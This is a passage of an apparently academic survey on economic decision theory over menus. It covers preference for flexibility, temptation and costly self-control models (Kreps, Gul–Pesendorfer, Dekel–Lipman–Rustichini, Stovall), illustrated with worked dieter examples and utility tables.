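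In the usual theory of choice under uncertainty, one infers how likely a person thinks rain is from her willingness to bet on it. This works because a dollar is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. It doesn't work for the diner, because her states differ in how much she values things. Dekel and colleagues suggest putting prices on the menu and assuming that money matters to her equally in every state. A dollar off the burger then helps her only when she arrives cold and orders it, so how much she values the discount in the morning reveals how likely she thinks that is. They leave open which axioms would justify such a model.

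Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, needs no such yardstick. His agent chooses among contracts whose menus depend on a public event. In his example, a retailer agrees with a supplier today on the quantities she may order tomorrow. By then she will know privately whether demand is high or low, but the contract can depend only on consumer confidence, which is public.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and the contract includes a lottery between a large and a small delivery that she would pick only if demand were high. She values a 10-percentage-point increase in its chance of a large delivery when confidence is high as much as a 20-point increase when confidence is low. Either increase helps her only if demand is high, and each point is then worth the same to her, so she must think high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is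 low. Suppose a similar comparison, using a lottery she would pick only if demand were low, implies that she thinks low demand is a third as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. She must then believe that the chance of high demand is 80% if confidence is high and 40% if it is low.

The method works only if the public event is informative enough. If the retailer thought high demand equally likely at either level of confidence, both ratios would be 1 and any probability would fit. In general, there must be at least as many independent sets of beliefs, one for each public event, as there are tastes to tell apart.

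The model also assumes that confidence changes the probability of high demand, but not the value of a large delivery when demand is high. Sadowski shows that this assumption does not restrict the retailer's choice among contracts. The model is therefore widely applicable, but her choice of contract could never show that the assumption is false. If high confidence also raised her profit on each sale, an observer using the method would mistake some of that extra profit for a higher probability of high demand.

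Repeated choices can also supply the missing information. Krishna and Sadowski (2012), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, consider someone who decides each period how much to consume and save, while her tastes fluctuate. From her choices they recover both her beliefs about how her tastes will change and her discount rate. In their model, a person with a greater preference for flexibility has more widely spread beliefs about her tastes. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, instead use what people later choose from their menus.

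### Contingencies nobody has thought of

Kreps later reinterpreted his theorem to cover unforeseen events. People know that things will happen which they have not thought of, and a model with a fixed list of possible events seems unable to represent this. Assigning unforeseen events a probability of zero doesn't help. As Dekel and colleagues point out in their 1998 survey, short-term contracts are attractive partly because it is easier to foresee what will matter next month than what will matter in ten years. People who gave every unforeseen event a probability of zero would see no such advantage. To study a person who expects the unforeseen, Kreps proposed looking instead at "how much flexibility he wishes to preserve in the future". Someone who can't say what might go wrong can still choose to keep her options open, and that choice shows she knows her list of possible events is incomplete.

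Subjective states then stand in for the events she has not thought of. She can't list what might happen on the day of the lunch, but she behaves as though she had listed every way she might feel about the food. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, reach a similar conclusion with an agent who can only partly rank her future decisions in advance. She values flexibility because she wants her earlier and later choices to be consistent.

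Dekel and colleagues adopted the unforeseen-contingencies reading as their main motivation but acknowledged its difficulties. If the diner has foreseen every taste she might have, it is not obvious what remains unforeseen. One can reply that she only behaves as if she had foreseen them all, and they declined to choose between the two views. This question matters for contracts. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that if the parties know all the payoffs that could arise, a contract can achieve just as much even when they cannot describe the physical events behind those payoffs. Whether this result applies to people with unforeseen contingencies depends on whether those people literally foresee the payoffs.

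A deeper worry is that nobody had shown what the model leaves out. Daniel Ellsberg had done this for subjective probability by describing sensible-looking choices between bets that no assignment of probabilities could explain. In 2001 Dekel and colleagues were still asking for an equivalent for unforeseen contingencies, a sensible choice that their axioms exclude. An obvious candidate is the pessimist who judges a menu by the worst state, but her choices look the same as those of someone who has foreseen everything and is merely cautious about the odds. They thought it more promising to drop the assumption that the agent knows every action open to her. For example, a diner who has never heard of dumplings cannot say in the morning what they would add to the menu.

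## Temptation and costly self-control

No list of future tastes that all count in a menu's favour can explain a dieter who wants the burger gone, because her ranking breaks monotonicity. Gul and Pesendorfer looked for a small change to the standard model that would explain her. They kept three of its axioms: the agent's ranking of menus is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies independence for mixtures of menus. They dropped the standard axiom, under which adding a worse menu to a better one changes nothing, and replaced it with set betweenness:

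if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

Adding a worse restaurant's dishes to a better one's menu may now make the diner worse off, but never so much that the diner would prefer the worse restaurant on its own. The axiom allows ties, so an ordinary agent satisfies it too. Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to stay close enough to the standard model that temptation alone would explain any difference in behaviour.

### Why the combined menu ranks in between

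Set betweenness isn't obvious, and Gul and Pesendorfer defend it with three assumptions about temptation. The first is that a dish the diner doesn't order never makes her better off. The second is that she could rank all the dishes by how much they tempt her. The third is that only the most tempting dish on the menu affects her, so if the menu already has a burger, adding a less tempting plate of fish doesn't make her any worse off.

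Suppose two restaurants combine their menus, and she orders x from the combined menu while y tempts her most. She could also have ordered x at the restaurant it came from, with no more temptation and perhaps less, so that restaurant's menu is at least as good as the combined one. The combined menu is in turn at least as good as the menu y came from, because it offers everything on that menu and y is the strongest temptation on both. If x and y came from the same menu, both comparisons apply to it, so the combined menu is exactly as good as that one.

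Gul and Pesendorfer also give a formal version, in which the agent ranks pairs of a menu and a choice from it. They say that y tempts x if the agent would rather choose x when it is the only option than when y is also available. Their axioms for pairs are that a smaller menu never hurts if the choice stays the same, that two options never tempt each other, and that adding y to a menu can make the same choice worse only if y tempts everything already on the menu. With a continuity condition, these imply set betweenness. The main theorem uses only rankings of menus, because choices can't reveal the whole ranking of pairs. If a diner always orders salad from a three-dish menu, no experiment will show whether she would rather have eaten the fish or the burger from that same menu.

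The assumptions can fail, for instance if two snacks are harder to resist than one.

### Putting numbers on the struggle

Gul and Pesendorfer's first theorem is that the four axioms hold exactly when there are two functions u and v, both continuous and both obeying expected utility, that give the value of every menu as

U(A) = [the highest u(x) + v(x) among the options x in A] − [the highest v(y) among the options y in A]

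or, in short, max(u + v) − max v. On a singleton menu the v terms cancel and leave u, so u is the commitment ranking. The other function, v, is the temptation ranking. If the agent chooses x, the value of the menu is also equal to

u(x) − [max v − v(x)]

The part in brackets is the self-control cost. It is zero if she takes the most tempting option and positive otherwise. When she later chooses from the menu, she picks the option with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between what she would commit to and what tempts her.

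To the dieter's earlier utilities, which become her u, Dean adds a v for each dish:

| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Every menu now has a value:

| Menu | She orders | Self-control cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | Salad | 0 | 4 |
| {fish} | Fish | 0 | 2 |
| {burger} | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| {salad, fish} | Salad | 1 | 3 |
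| {salad, burger} | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| {fish, burger} | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| {salad, fish, burger} | Burger | 0 | 1 |

She resists the fish at a self-control cost of 1 and yields to the burger. With the burger on the menu, yielding is better for her because eating the salad would be worth 4 − 4 = 0, while eating the burger is worth 1. In general, when a worse but more tempting dish joins a single dish, she loses the smaller of the u she gives up by eating it and the self-control cost of resisting it. For the burger, these are 3 and 4. If the restaurant instead served a small burger with a u of 1 and a v of 2, she would resist it, and {salad, burger} would be worth 2.

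Because her orders maximize u + v, the model implies that anyone who can turn down the fish for the salad, and the burger for the fish, can also turn down the burger for the salad. Dean questions this implication. A person could plausibly make each of the two small sacrifices and still fail to make the large one.

### Working back from bookings to cravings

The proof constructs u and v from the ranking of menus alone. The first three axioms give a linear utility U for menus, which makes u easy to define as u(x) = U({x}).

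Temptation is harder to find, because it shows only in the damage it does. Take a pair in which the agent resists, so that {a} ≻ {a, b} ≻ {b}. For the dieter, a could be salad and b fish. If the formula is right, she chooses a, and b affects the value of the menu only by tempting her. Changing b slightly must then change the menu's value through v alone. So replace b with a lottery that usually yields b but yields x with a small probability δ, small enough that she still resists, and define

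v(x) = [U({a, b}) − U({a, (1 − δ)b + δx})] / δ

With δ = 0.1, we can recover v correctly from the dieter's bookings. Replacing the fish with a 90% chance of fish and a 10% chance of a burger lowers the value of the menu from 3 to 2.7, so v(burger) = 0.3/0.1 = 3. Replacing the fish with a 90% chance of fish and a 10% chance of salad raises the value to 3.1, so v(salad) = −1. For the fish, v(fish) = 0. All three numbers are 1 lower than in the table, but a constant added to v raises both maxima in the formula equally and cancels out.

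Much of the proof shows that an observer who started from a different pair would reach the same v. The key step is to mix two menus, {x, y} and {a, b}, where the agent chooses x over the temptation y and a over the temptation b. The mixture has four items, but Gul and Pesendorfer show that only two of them matter: the blend of x and a, and the blend of y and b. This allows them to measure temptations from different pairs on one scale.

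After checking that the formula works for pairs, they extend it to longer menus by showing that any finite menu is exactly as good as some pair drawn from it:

U(A) = max over x of [min over y of U({x, y})]

By set betweenness, a combined menu is never worse than the worst of its parts and never better than the best. The argument uses each bound once. If a dish x on the menu is paired with each dish in turn, the pairs together make up the whole menu, so the menu is at least as good as the worst pair containing x. This holds for every x, so the menu is at least as good as the best of these worst pairs. The worst pairs for all the dishes also make up the whole menu when combined, so the menu is no better than the best of them. The whole menu is therefore exactly as good as the best of the worst pairs.

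With the small burger on the menu, the worst pair containing salad is {salad, burger}, worth 2, while the worst pairs for fish and for the burger are each worth 1. The menu of all three dishes is therefore worth 2, the value of the pair made up of the dish she will eat and the dish she will have to resist. The result extends to infinite menus by continuity, since they are limits of finite ones.

The resulting u and v share a unit, except in degenerate cases such as an agent whom nothing tempts. One can move the zero of either scale, but multiplying u by a factor requires multiplying v by the same factor. So it is meaningful to say that resisting the fish lowers the dieter's utility half as much as having to eat it instead of the salad.

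### When resistance becomes too expensive

Suppose the dieter's cravings grow while her commitment ranking stays as it is. If v doubles, resisting the fish costs 2, exactly what she gains by eating salad instead. If v triples, she orders the fish. As the multiple grows without limit, v alone comes to decide what she eats, and the value of a menu approaches

U(A) = the highest u(x) among the options in A with the highest v

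In the Strotz case, temptation is overwhelming. The agent picks whatever tempts her most and uses u only to break ties. She judges that choice in advance by u.

In the limit, though, the ranking is no longer continuous. Suppose a menu contains the fish and a surprise plate, which is a burger with probability p and a salad otherwise. The surprise plate's u is 4 − 3p and its v is 4p. If p is slightly below one quarter, the fish is slightly more tempting, so an agent who can't resist eats it and the menu is worth 2. At exactly one quarter the two are equally tempting, so she takes the surprise plate and the menu is worth 3.25. A tiny increase in p has raised the value of the menu by 1.25. The original dieter has no such jump. At p = 0.24 she takes the surprise plate and incurs a self-control cost of 0.04, so the menu is worth 3.24.

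Full continuity would rule out most agents who never resist temptation. If an agent gives in to temptation when facing one pair of options and isn't tempted at all by another, she would have to show self-control at some mixture of the two pairs. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore weaken the axiom so that when a sequence of menus approaches a limit, the value may jump up at the limit, but not down. This also explains why ties go to the option with the higher u. Gul and Pesendorfer add two milder conditions, one on mixtures and one on singleton menus.

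With this change, the axioms hold exactly when the ranking follows either the self-control formula or the limiting one. They therefore rule out an agent who can resist fish with effort but cannot resist burgers at all. The dieter in the table yields to the burger only because resisting has a self-control cost of 4 and raises u by only 3. If the salad's u rose to 6, she would resist. In the Strotz case, she would eat the burger however high the salad's u was.

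### Wanting commitment and having self-control

Gul and Pesendorfer define preference for commitment separately from self-control, so a person who wants fewer options is not necessarily bad at resisting them. One person has a greater preference for commitment than another if she would prefer a smaller menu whenever the other would. She has more self-control if she resists temptation at every menu where the other does.

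The formula turns both definitions into comparisons of utilities. Preference for commitment depends on how far apart u and v are. If one person has less of this preference than another, the indifference curves of her u and v both lie between those of the other person's u and v. Self-control depends in the same way on the distance between v and u + v, because u + v determines what a person orders. Many pairs of people can't be compared, since each may want protection from something that doesn't tempt the other.

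If the dieter's v triples, her rankings of dishes by u and by v stay the same, so she wants commitment at the same menus as before. But she now eats the fish she used to refuse, so she has less self-control.

Or compare her with a diner who thinks better of burgers and feels half the temptation:

| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Burger | 3 | 2 | 5 |

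The two women have the same u + v, so they order the same meal from every menu, and they resist temptation at the same menus. Both eat the burger when offered {fish, burger}. The dieter would have paid to have the burger removed from the menu, while the other woman is happy with her lunch. They have equal self-control and differ only in that the dieter has a stronger preference for commitment. Someone who pays for a commitment device may therefore be no worse than other people at resisting temptation.

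Dean points out that the model can't separate willpower from temptation. It seems possible for two people to agree about what is best for them and feel the same temptations, yet differ in willpower. But in this model u and v fix the cost of resisting, so two people who share both must find it equally costly to resist. Tripling v could mean stronger cravings or a weaker will. Dean mentions an alternative by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, in which the agent has a separate stock of willpower. The agent chooses the option with the highest u among those whose v is within that stock of the highest v on the menu.

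### A dieter who does not change her mind

Strotz's dieter changes her tastes between morning and lunchtime, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter has the same preferences all day, over both what she eats and the menu she chooses it from. She values salad at 4 when no burger is available. From the menu {salad, burger}, she values the burger at 1 and the salad at 0. When she orders the burger at lunchtime, she makes the choice that she thought in the morning would be best if a burger were on the menu.

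*Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) gives the example of a man who commits himself never to smoke again, but smokes when someone unexpectedly offers him a pack of cigarettes. He may still wish that nobody had offered him the pack, even though his behaviour looks like a reversal. He first chose whether to have cigarettes around, and later chose what to do once they were there.

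The two accounts differ over whether removing a temptation makes a person better off. On Strotz's account, taking away the burger pleases the morning self and frustrates the lunchtime self, so it is a clear gain only if one of them has priority. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model there is only one person, and she is strictly better off, with a utility of 4 instead of 1. This difference remains when temptation is overwhelming, but both accounts then predict the same bookings and the same lunches, so behaviour alone can't settle that part of the disagreement.

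The predictions differ when people resist temptation. Strotz's planner wants to remove an option only if she would otherwise choose it, whereas an agent with self-control may also want to remove one she would refuse. An agent resists temptation at a menu exactly when she would prefer some smaller menu from which she would make the same choice. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this condition is equivalent to their other descriptions of self-control.

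Gul and Pesendorfer's 2002 paper applies the point to savings. Two assets pay the same amount on the same date, but savers can sell only one of them early. Savers start with equal holdings and can trade freely. In equilibrium, a saver with self-control doesn't sell early, but being able to do so tempts her to spend the money, and resisting takes effort. She is therefore willing to pay extra for the asset she can't sell. If her utility is logarithmic and the temptation to spend now weighs as much as her ordinary utility from current consumption, their formula gives the liquid asset a price equal to 60% of the illiquid one's.

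A saver of Strotz's kind would pay no such premium while she held any of the liquid asset. The illiquid asset helps her only if it stops her from spending, and she could still sell some of the liquid asset and spend the money. Narayana Kocherlakota showed that such savers would specialise, some holding only liquid assets and the rest only illiquid ones. Real households own both houses and bank accounts. This is evidence for costly self-control if people buy houses partly to tie up their money, though most also need somewhere to live.

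A compulsory pension gives a similar contrast. Suppose it pays no interest and a worker saves something on top of it. The pension can only make Strotz's worker worse off, because it doesn't force her to save more and she could have saved the same money at a better rate. A worker with self-control may gain if interest rates are low enough, because the money withheld from her pay no longer tempts her.

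### Temptation in every period

People who diet or save face temptation more than once. Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, extended the model to an infinite horizon. An option now consists of something to consume today together with a menu for tomorrow, and tomorrow's options have the same structure. Consider a saver with wealth w who earns interest at rate r, discounts the future by a factor δ, and feels tempted only by spending now. The value of her wealth is

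W(w) = max over c of [u(c) + v(c) + δW((1 + r)(w − c))] − v(w)

The last term is v(w) because nothing tempts her more than spending everything at once. If she saves a little more, she gives up u′(c) + v′(c) today. In return she gets

δ(1 + r)[u′(c₊) + v′(c₊) − v′(w₊)]

where c₊ and w₊ are next period's consumption and wealth. At the best plan the two are equal. The term with the minus sign doesn't appear in ordinary models of saving. It is there because a larger bank balance next year will be a larger temptation next year.

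The model can explain the common laboratory finding that many people choose a small reward today over a larger one next week, but prefer the larger reward if the experimenter delays both by a month. If the delayed choice is binding, neither reward is available when the person decides, so v does not affect the choice. When one of the rewards is available immediately, v makes it more attractive. The person's underlying preferences are the same in both cases.

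Immediate gambles can be tempting in the same way. In their 2002 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer consider a v that rises faster and faster with current consumption, which makes the chance of a large win attractive. The agent uses u + v to judge a casino bet, because it pays at once. She uses u alone to judge a share that pays next year, and can be quite cautious about it.

Economists more often explain the switch between rewards by quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak introduced and Laibson applied to consumption. The person gives weight 1 to utility today and weights βδ, βδ², βδ³, ... to utility in later periods, with β below 1. She is impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow but more patient when choosing between next year and the year after. When next year arrives, she is impatient again. Economists usually model her choices as a game between her successive selves,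 which typically has many equilibria when the horizon is infinite.

Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2010), in *Temptation and Taxation*, connected the two approaches by making quasi-hyperbolic discounting itself the temptation. Their agent has the patient commitment utility u(c) + δW, where W is the value of tomorrow's menu. Her temptation utility is γ[u(c) + βδW], and γ measures its strength. She therefore chooses by the sum of the two, which amounts to maximising

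u(c) + δ × [(1 + βγ)/(1 + γ)] × W

With γ = 0 the fraction is 1, and she is an ordinary patient saver. With β = 0.7 and γ = 1 it is 0.85, so she behaves less impatiently than she would if she followed temptation alone. As γ grows, the fraction falls towards 0.7 and her saving approaches that of a quasi-hyperbolic discounter. But she still values her situation by the patient utility, which suggests using that utility to judge her welfare.

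The connection is less clear-cut over an infinite horizon. The working-paper version, Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2000), also titled *Temptation and Taxation*, reports that the equation for W can have several solutions when β is above zero, much like the multiple equilibria it was meant to avoid. When β is zero, so that the agent wants to spend everything immediately, the solution is unique. Lipman and Pesendorfer add that the Strotz utility is usually not well defined with an infinite horizon, because the maximisation problem behind it has no solution. The published paper uses a long but finite horizon.

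The working paper also has an example in which markets make people worse off without changing what they consume. In a two-period economy, each consumer either runs her own small farm or trades at market prices. Her consumption in each period is the same either way. But the market also offers combinations of consumption that the farm could never produce. Some of these are very tempting, and turning them down takes more self-control.

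Krusell and colleagues find that a government should subsidise saving when people are tempted to be too impatient, because a subsidy raises welfare by making it less attractive to give in. With logarithmic utility, the best subsidy rises over time for any finite horizon and approaches a constant as the horizon grows. Chamley and Judd's well-known result that the long-run tax on capital should be zero applies to savers who face no temptation.

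### What the cost refers to

One objection to this account is that the self-control cost is only an "as if" term. The axioms are about which menus a person prefers. If she satisfies them, she ranks menus as if resisting the fish cost her one unit, but she may not feel any strain. Different mechanisms can produce the same ranking. Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, model self-control as a struggle between two selves, and the base version of their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. They use the model to explain why people find temptation harder to resist when they have a lot on their minds.

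In their 2002 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer defend using choices as the evidence for the cost of self-control. Psychologists describe addicts and people under stress as acting against their own interests, but economists who infer interests from choices have no outside standard by which to check this. They can, however, observe how somebody chooses before the temptation arrives. The dieter would give up one unit to have the fish removed, although she would order salad anyway, and the cost measures that sacrifice. On this view, whether the cost is real beyond such choices makes no difference to the model's predictions.

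This answer works well for predicting bookings, but it leaves open what v stands for, and people have used the model in very different ways. Larry Epstein, for example, has used it to model tempting beliefs. A homeowner may know that floods in the next town are not evidence about her own risk, but still expect to panic after one and buy too much insurance. She may therefore want to fix her policy in advance. Lipman and Pesendorfer noted that there was still no evidence of people seeking commitment for this reason.

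In an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, the temptation is to be generous. Each subject could divide $10 with a stranger, or take $9 and leave without the stranger ever hearing about the $10. Eleven of the 40 subjects took the $9. Two of the eleven had intended to give the stranger nothing, so they paid a dollar to remove an option they did not plan to use. In the formula, sharing has a high v, and refusing to share carries a self-control cost. Dillenberger and Sadowski, who model such behaviour, call that cost shame.

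## Several temptations, uncertain temptations and rising costs of resistance

Gul and Pesendorfer's model assumes that only the most tempting dish on a menu affects the diner, and that she knows in the morning which dish that will be. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) describes two dieters who seem ordinary but whose preferences the model cannot explain. One finds a menu with two tempting snacks worse than a menu with only one of them, and the other is glad when a second dessert is added to the menu.

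### Two snacks and a compromise dessert

The first dieter wants to eat broccoli, but the restaurant may also serve chocolate cake, crisps or both. She ranks the menus like this:

{broccoli} ≻ {broccoli, cake} ~ {broccoli, crisps} ≻ {broccoli, cake, crisps}

The last menu combines the two before it, so by set betweenness it should be exactly as good as they are, but she finds it worse.

She could have either of two reasons. She may not know what she will crave. If she wants something salty she can ignore cake but not crisps, and if she wants something sweet it is the other way round, so a second snack adds to the days on which she gives in. Or both snacks may tempt her at once, so that refusing the two together takes more effort than refusing one. Dekel and colleagues use the same utilities for both stories:

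| | u | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Crisps | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the first story, v₁ and v₂ are equally likely, and a menu is worth the average of its two self-control values. With the menu {broccoli, cake}, the cake doesn't tempt her on a salty day, and she gets 3. On a sweet day, refusing the cake would lower her utility by 6 − 2 = 4, more than the 3 she gains from broccoli, so she eats the cake and gets 0. The menu is worth 1.5, and so is {broccoli, crisps}. With both snacks available, she gives in every day, and the menu is worth 0.

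In the second story, she feels both temptations every day, and their costs add up. She now eats the broccoli from every menu, which leaves her with 3 − 4 = −1 when one snack is available and 3 − 8 = −5 when both are. Even if she gave in and ate the cake from the full menu, she would still incur a cost of 6 for the crisps. Dekel and colleagues call this odd, but they suggest possible reasons for it, such as a failed attempt to hold out or a conflict over which snack to give in to.

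The second dieter faces high-fat ice cream and low-fat frozen yogurt. She ranks {broccoli, yogurt} above {yogurt}, because she wants a chance to keep to her diet. She also ranks {broccoli, ice cream, yogurt} above {broccoli, ice cream}, because yogurt would satisfy a craving with less damage.

Each ranking makes sense by itself, but Gul and Pesendorfer's model does not allow both. In that model, the first ranking implies she would choose broccoli over yogurt. Since she always maximizes the same u + v, she would then never eat yogurt when broccoli was available, and adding yogurt to a menu with broccoli could only tempt her.

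The conflict disappears if she is unsure whether she will have a craving. Let u be 6 for broccoli, 4 for yogurt and 0 for ice cream, and let v be 0, 6 and 8 for the same foods. Half the time she feels no temptation and follows u, and the other half she has the self-control problem of the previous section.

| Menu | Calm day | Craving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {yogurt} | Yogurt, 4 | Yogurt, 4 | 4 |
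| {broccoli, yogurt} | Broccoli, 6 | Yogurt, 4 | 5 |
| {broccoli, ice cream} | Broccoli, 6 | Ice cream, 0 | 3 |
| {yogurt, ice cream} | Yogurt, 4 | Yogurt, 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 |
| {broccoli, ice cream, yogurt} | Broccoli, 6 | Yogurt, 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 |

(The published paper gives 5 for the last menu, but its own utilities give 4. The ordering is the same either way.) This dieter also violates set betweenness, since two menus worth 3 each combine into one worth 4. The combined menu is worth more because only it lets her have broccoli on calm days and yogurt on the others.

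### What temptation alone can explain

Dekel and colleagues wanted to find every menu ranking that one could attribute to temptation in an otherwise standard agent. Their general form is

V(A) = Σ qᵢ × [the highest u(x) − cᵢ(x, A) among the options x in A]

Each i is a possible case, occurring with probability qᵢ, in which certain temptations are active. The cost cᵢ(x, A) is the sum, over the temptations v active in case i, of the gap between the highest value of v on the menu A and v(x). Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has one case and one temptation. The commitment ranking u is the same in every case, so the dieter knows what is good for her even if she is unsure what will tempt her.

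A ranking with finitely many positive and negative states has this form exactly when it satisfies two axioms. The first, desire for commitment, requires every menu to contain an option a such that {a} is at least as good as the whole menu. This excludes Kreps's diner, who may arrive warm or cold and ranks {salad, burger} above either dish alone. It also excludes a dieter who always takes the yogurt but prefers {yogurt, ice cream} to {yogurt} because she enjoys feeling virtuous about her choice.

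The second axiom is called "approximate improvements are chosen". Suppose adding yogurt improves {broccoli, ice cream}. Dekel and colleagues infer that the dieter must sometimes eat the yogurt, because in their view a dish she never eats cannot improve a menu, though it can tempt her. If she sometimes eats yogurt when both other dishes are available, she should sometimes eat it when only broccoli is. Since broccoli is better for her, she must strictly prefer {broccoli} both to {broccoli, yogurt} and to the full menu.

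Suppose adding b improves a menu A. Take any subset of A whose best commitment, a, is strictly better than b. Then {a} must be strictly better than that subset with b added. "Approximate" means that the rule also covers options that do not improve A themselves but have arbitrarily close neighbours that do.

A dieter could break this rule in at least two ways. A revolting pudding might put her off dessert, and so improve the menu even though she wouldn't eat it. Or she might ignore yogurt when it is the only dessert, so that {broccoli} ~ {broccoli, yogurt}, but still want it on the menu when there is also ice cream.

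The proof has to show that each positive state is a compromise between u and the temptations. If u and all the negative states ranked salad above fish, but some positive state ranked fish above salad, adding fish to {salad} would raise the best utility in that positive state without changing the best utility in any negative state. So {salad, fish} would be strictly better than either dish alone, which desire for commitment forbids. Each positive state must therefore be a weighted sum of u and the temptations, with no negative weights, by John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining several people's utilities into one. The weights on u become the probabilities qᵢ, and the second axiom ensures that none of them is zero.

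Each half of set betweenness gives a simpler model. If combining two menus never gives a menu better than both, the dieter knows exactly which temptations she will face, though there may be several. The yogurt example refutes this model. If combining two menus never gives a menu worse than both, and desire for commitment holds, she has a single temptation whose strength varies from day to day. The example with cake and crisps refutes this second model.

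### One craving at a time

The general form lets several temptations strike together, which is why giving in to the cake may not silence the crisps. Stovall (2010), in *Multiple Temptations*, assumes instead that exactly one temptation strikes, though the agent doesn't know in advance which:

U(A) = Σ qᵢ × {[the highest u + vᵢ in A] − [the highest vᵢ in A]}

This is the formula behind the first story about the snacks. Stovall separates it from the general form with two axioms, exclusion and inclusion. Exclusion means that adding a dish worse for the dieter than everything on the menu never helps. Inclusion means that adding a dish better for her than everything on the menu never hurts.

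Inclusion follows from the formula. If the new dish tempts her most, she can eat it without a struggle, and nothing already on the menu was better for her. If something else tempts her more, the new dish adds no temptation. Adding the dish therefore leaves her no worse off whichever craving strikes, and so no worse off on average.

With simultaneous temptations, inclusion can fail. In the second story about the snacks, {cake} is worth 0 and {broccoli, cake} is worth −1, so the dieter would rather have to eat the cake than be free to choose. Lipman and Pesendorfer suggest a more natural case, in which somebody is torn between a sweet snack and a salty one:

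{sweet} ≻ {salty} ≻ {sweet, salty}

Whichever she picks, she misses the other. This ranking fits the model with simultaneous temptations but not Stovall's, while the yogurt example fits Stovall's model but not the one with simultaneous temptations. Lipman and Pesendorfer also construct rankings that fit both models, although one has no uncertainty and the other never has two temptations at once.

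In Chatterjee and Krishna (2009), *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, the agent does not resist at all. With some probability ρ an "alter ego" makes the second choice, and otherwise she chooses as she would have wished in the morning. A menu is then worth

U(A) = (1 − ρ) × [the highest u in A] + ρ × u(the alter ego's choice from A)

The alter ego picks the dish with the highest v and breaks ties by u. A tiny change in how tempting a dish is can therefore make a menu's value jump, as in the Strotz case. The general form of Dekel and colleagues rules out such jumps.

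The model's most distinctive feature is that ρ is the same for every menu. Whenever a worse but more tempting dish is added to a single better one, the dieter loses the same fraction of the difference between them. By contrast, Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter loses half of the difference when fish is added to {salad} and all of it when a burger is added. According to Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, an earlier version of the alter-ego model let the probability depend on the menu and could reproduce such a ranking, but it was hard to interpret.

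Another test needs only plain dishes. Since the alter ego has only one ranking, whatever it takes from {broccoli, ice cream, yogurt} it would also take from a smaller menu that contains that dish. The full menu must therefore be exactly as good as {broccoli, ice cream} or exactly as good as {broccoli, yogurt}. But the yogurt dieter values the full menu at 4, strictly between {broccoli, ice cream} at 3 and {broccoli, yogurt} at 5. The cake and crisps example refutes the model in the same way, because the menu with both snacks is worse than either menu with one.

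An observer who sees only a person's menu rankings can't always tell whether that person resists temptation. Dekel and Lipman prove that every ranking that fits Stovall's model also fits a model in which the person always gives in to a random craving.

### Too much commitment and too little

So far the dieter could remove a dish completely, but few real commitments are so exact. Dekel and colleagues point out that people usually pay for something that changes their incentives, such as an account with a withdrawal penalty. They sometimes find afterwards that they did not need it or that it was not enough. A tempted but otherwise rational agent who knew exactly which temptations they would face would make neither mistake.

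Suppose a town has an ice-cream parlour, and a visit after lunch leaves the dieter 6 units worse off by her morning ranking. She can book a restaurant further from it, but each minute of distance leaves her 0.2 units worse off. Three kinds of day are equally likely. On the first she has no craving, on the second she would walk up to 5 minutes for ice cream, and on the third up to 20.

A table 6 minutes away costs her 1.2 units and keeps her from the ice cream one day in three, which is worth 2 on average. A table 21 minutes away costs 4.2 and keeps her from it two days in three, which is worth 4. She therefore books the nearer table. When no craving comes, she has travelled for nothing, which is over-commitment. When the strong craving comes, she has travelled and still goes to the parlour, which is under-commitment. She regrets the booking two days in three, even though it was the best one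 she could make.

If she knew in the morning which kind of day it was, she would book next door on a calm day and just far enough away to stay out of the parlour on either of the others. So people who abandon their commitments, or pay for ones they turn out not to need, do not necessarily forecast badly.

Several temptations make it even harder to choose a commitment. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, someone who is tempted only to overspend can commit to a minimum level of savings. If she is also tempted to put off home repairs, that commitment may make things worse by giving her an excuse not to spend money on them.

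### A credit card in a block of ice

All these models hold the commitment ranking fixed. Real dieters may also be unsure what is best for them, but a model that let u vary along with v would exclude nothing beyond what the positive and negative states already exclude. One can take any ranking represented by such states, distribute the negative states among the positive ones in any way, subtract them, and call each remainder a possible u. Since the distribution is arbitrary, an observer could not tell which of these u's the person considered possible.

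*Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (Stovall 2018) avoids this problem by adding a date. The agent first chooses a set of menus, later a menu from that set, and finally an option from that menu. At the middle date she learns what is best for her, and she faces temptation only at the last date.

Stovall illustrates this with the advice that people who overspend should freeze their credit card in a block of ice. Someone who cuts up her card commits herself to low spending, while someone who keeps it in her wallet decides in the shop, where the temptation is. The ice takes a few hours to thaw, so a person who freezes her card has to decide at home whether she will need it.

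Two of Stovall's axioms correspond to these comparisons. Having more menus to choose from at the middle date never makes the agent worse off, so she should like the frozen card at least as much as the cut-up one. She also never minds being able to narrow her options before temptation arrives, so she should like the frozen card at least as much as the one in her wallet. If she would rather cut the card up than freeze it, the model is wrong about her, perhaps because she expects to be tempted at home as well. If the model fits, her choices among sets of menus do identify her possible u's and v's.

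### When a large cake sells the small one

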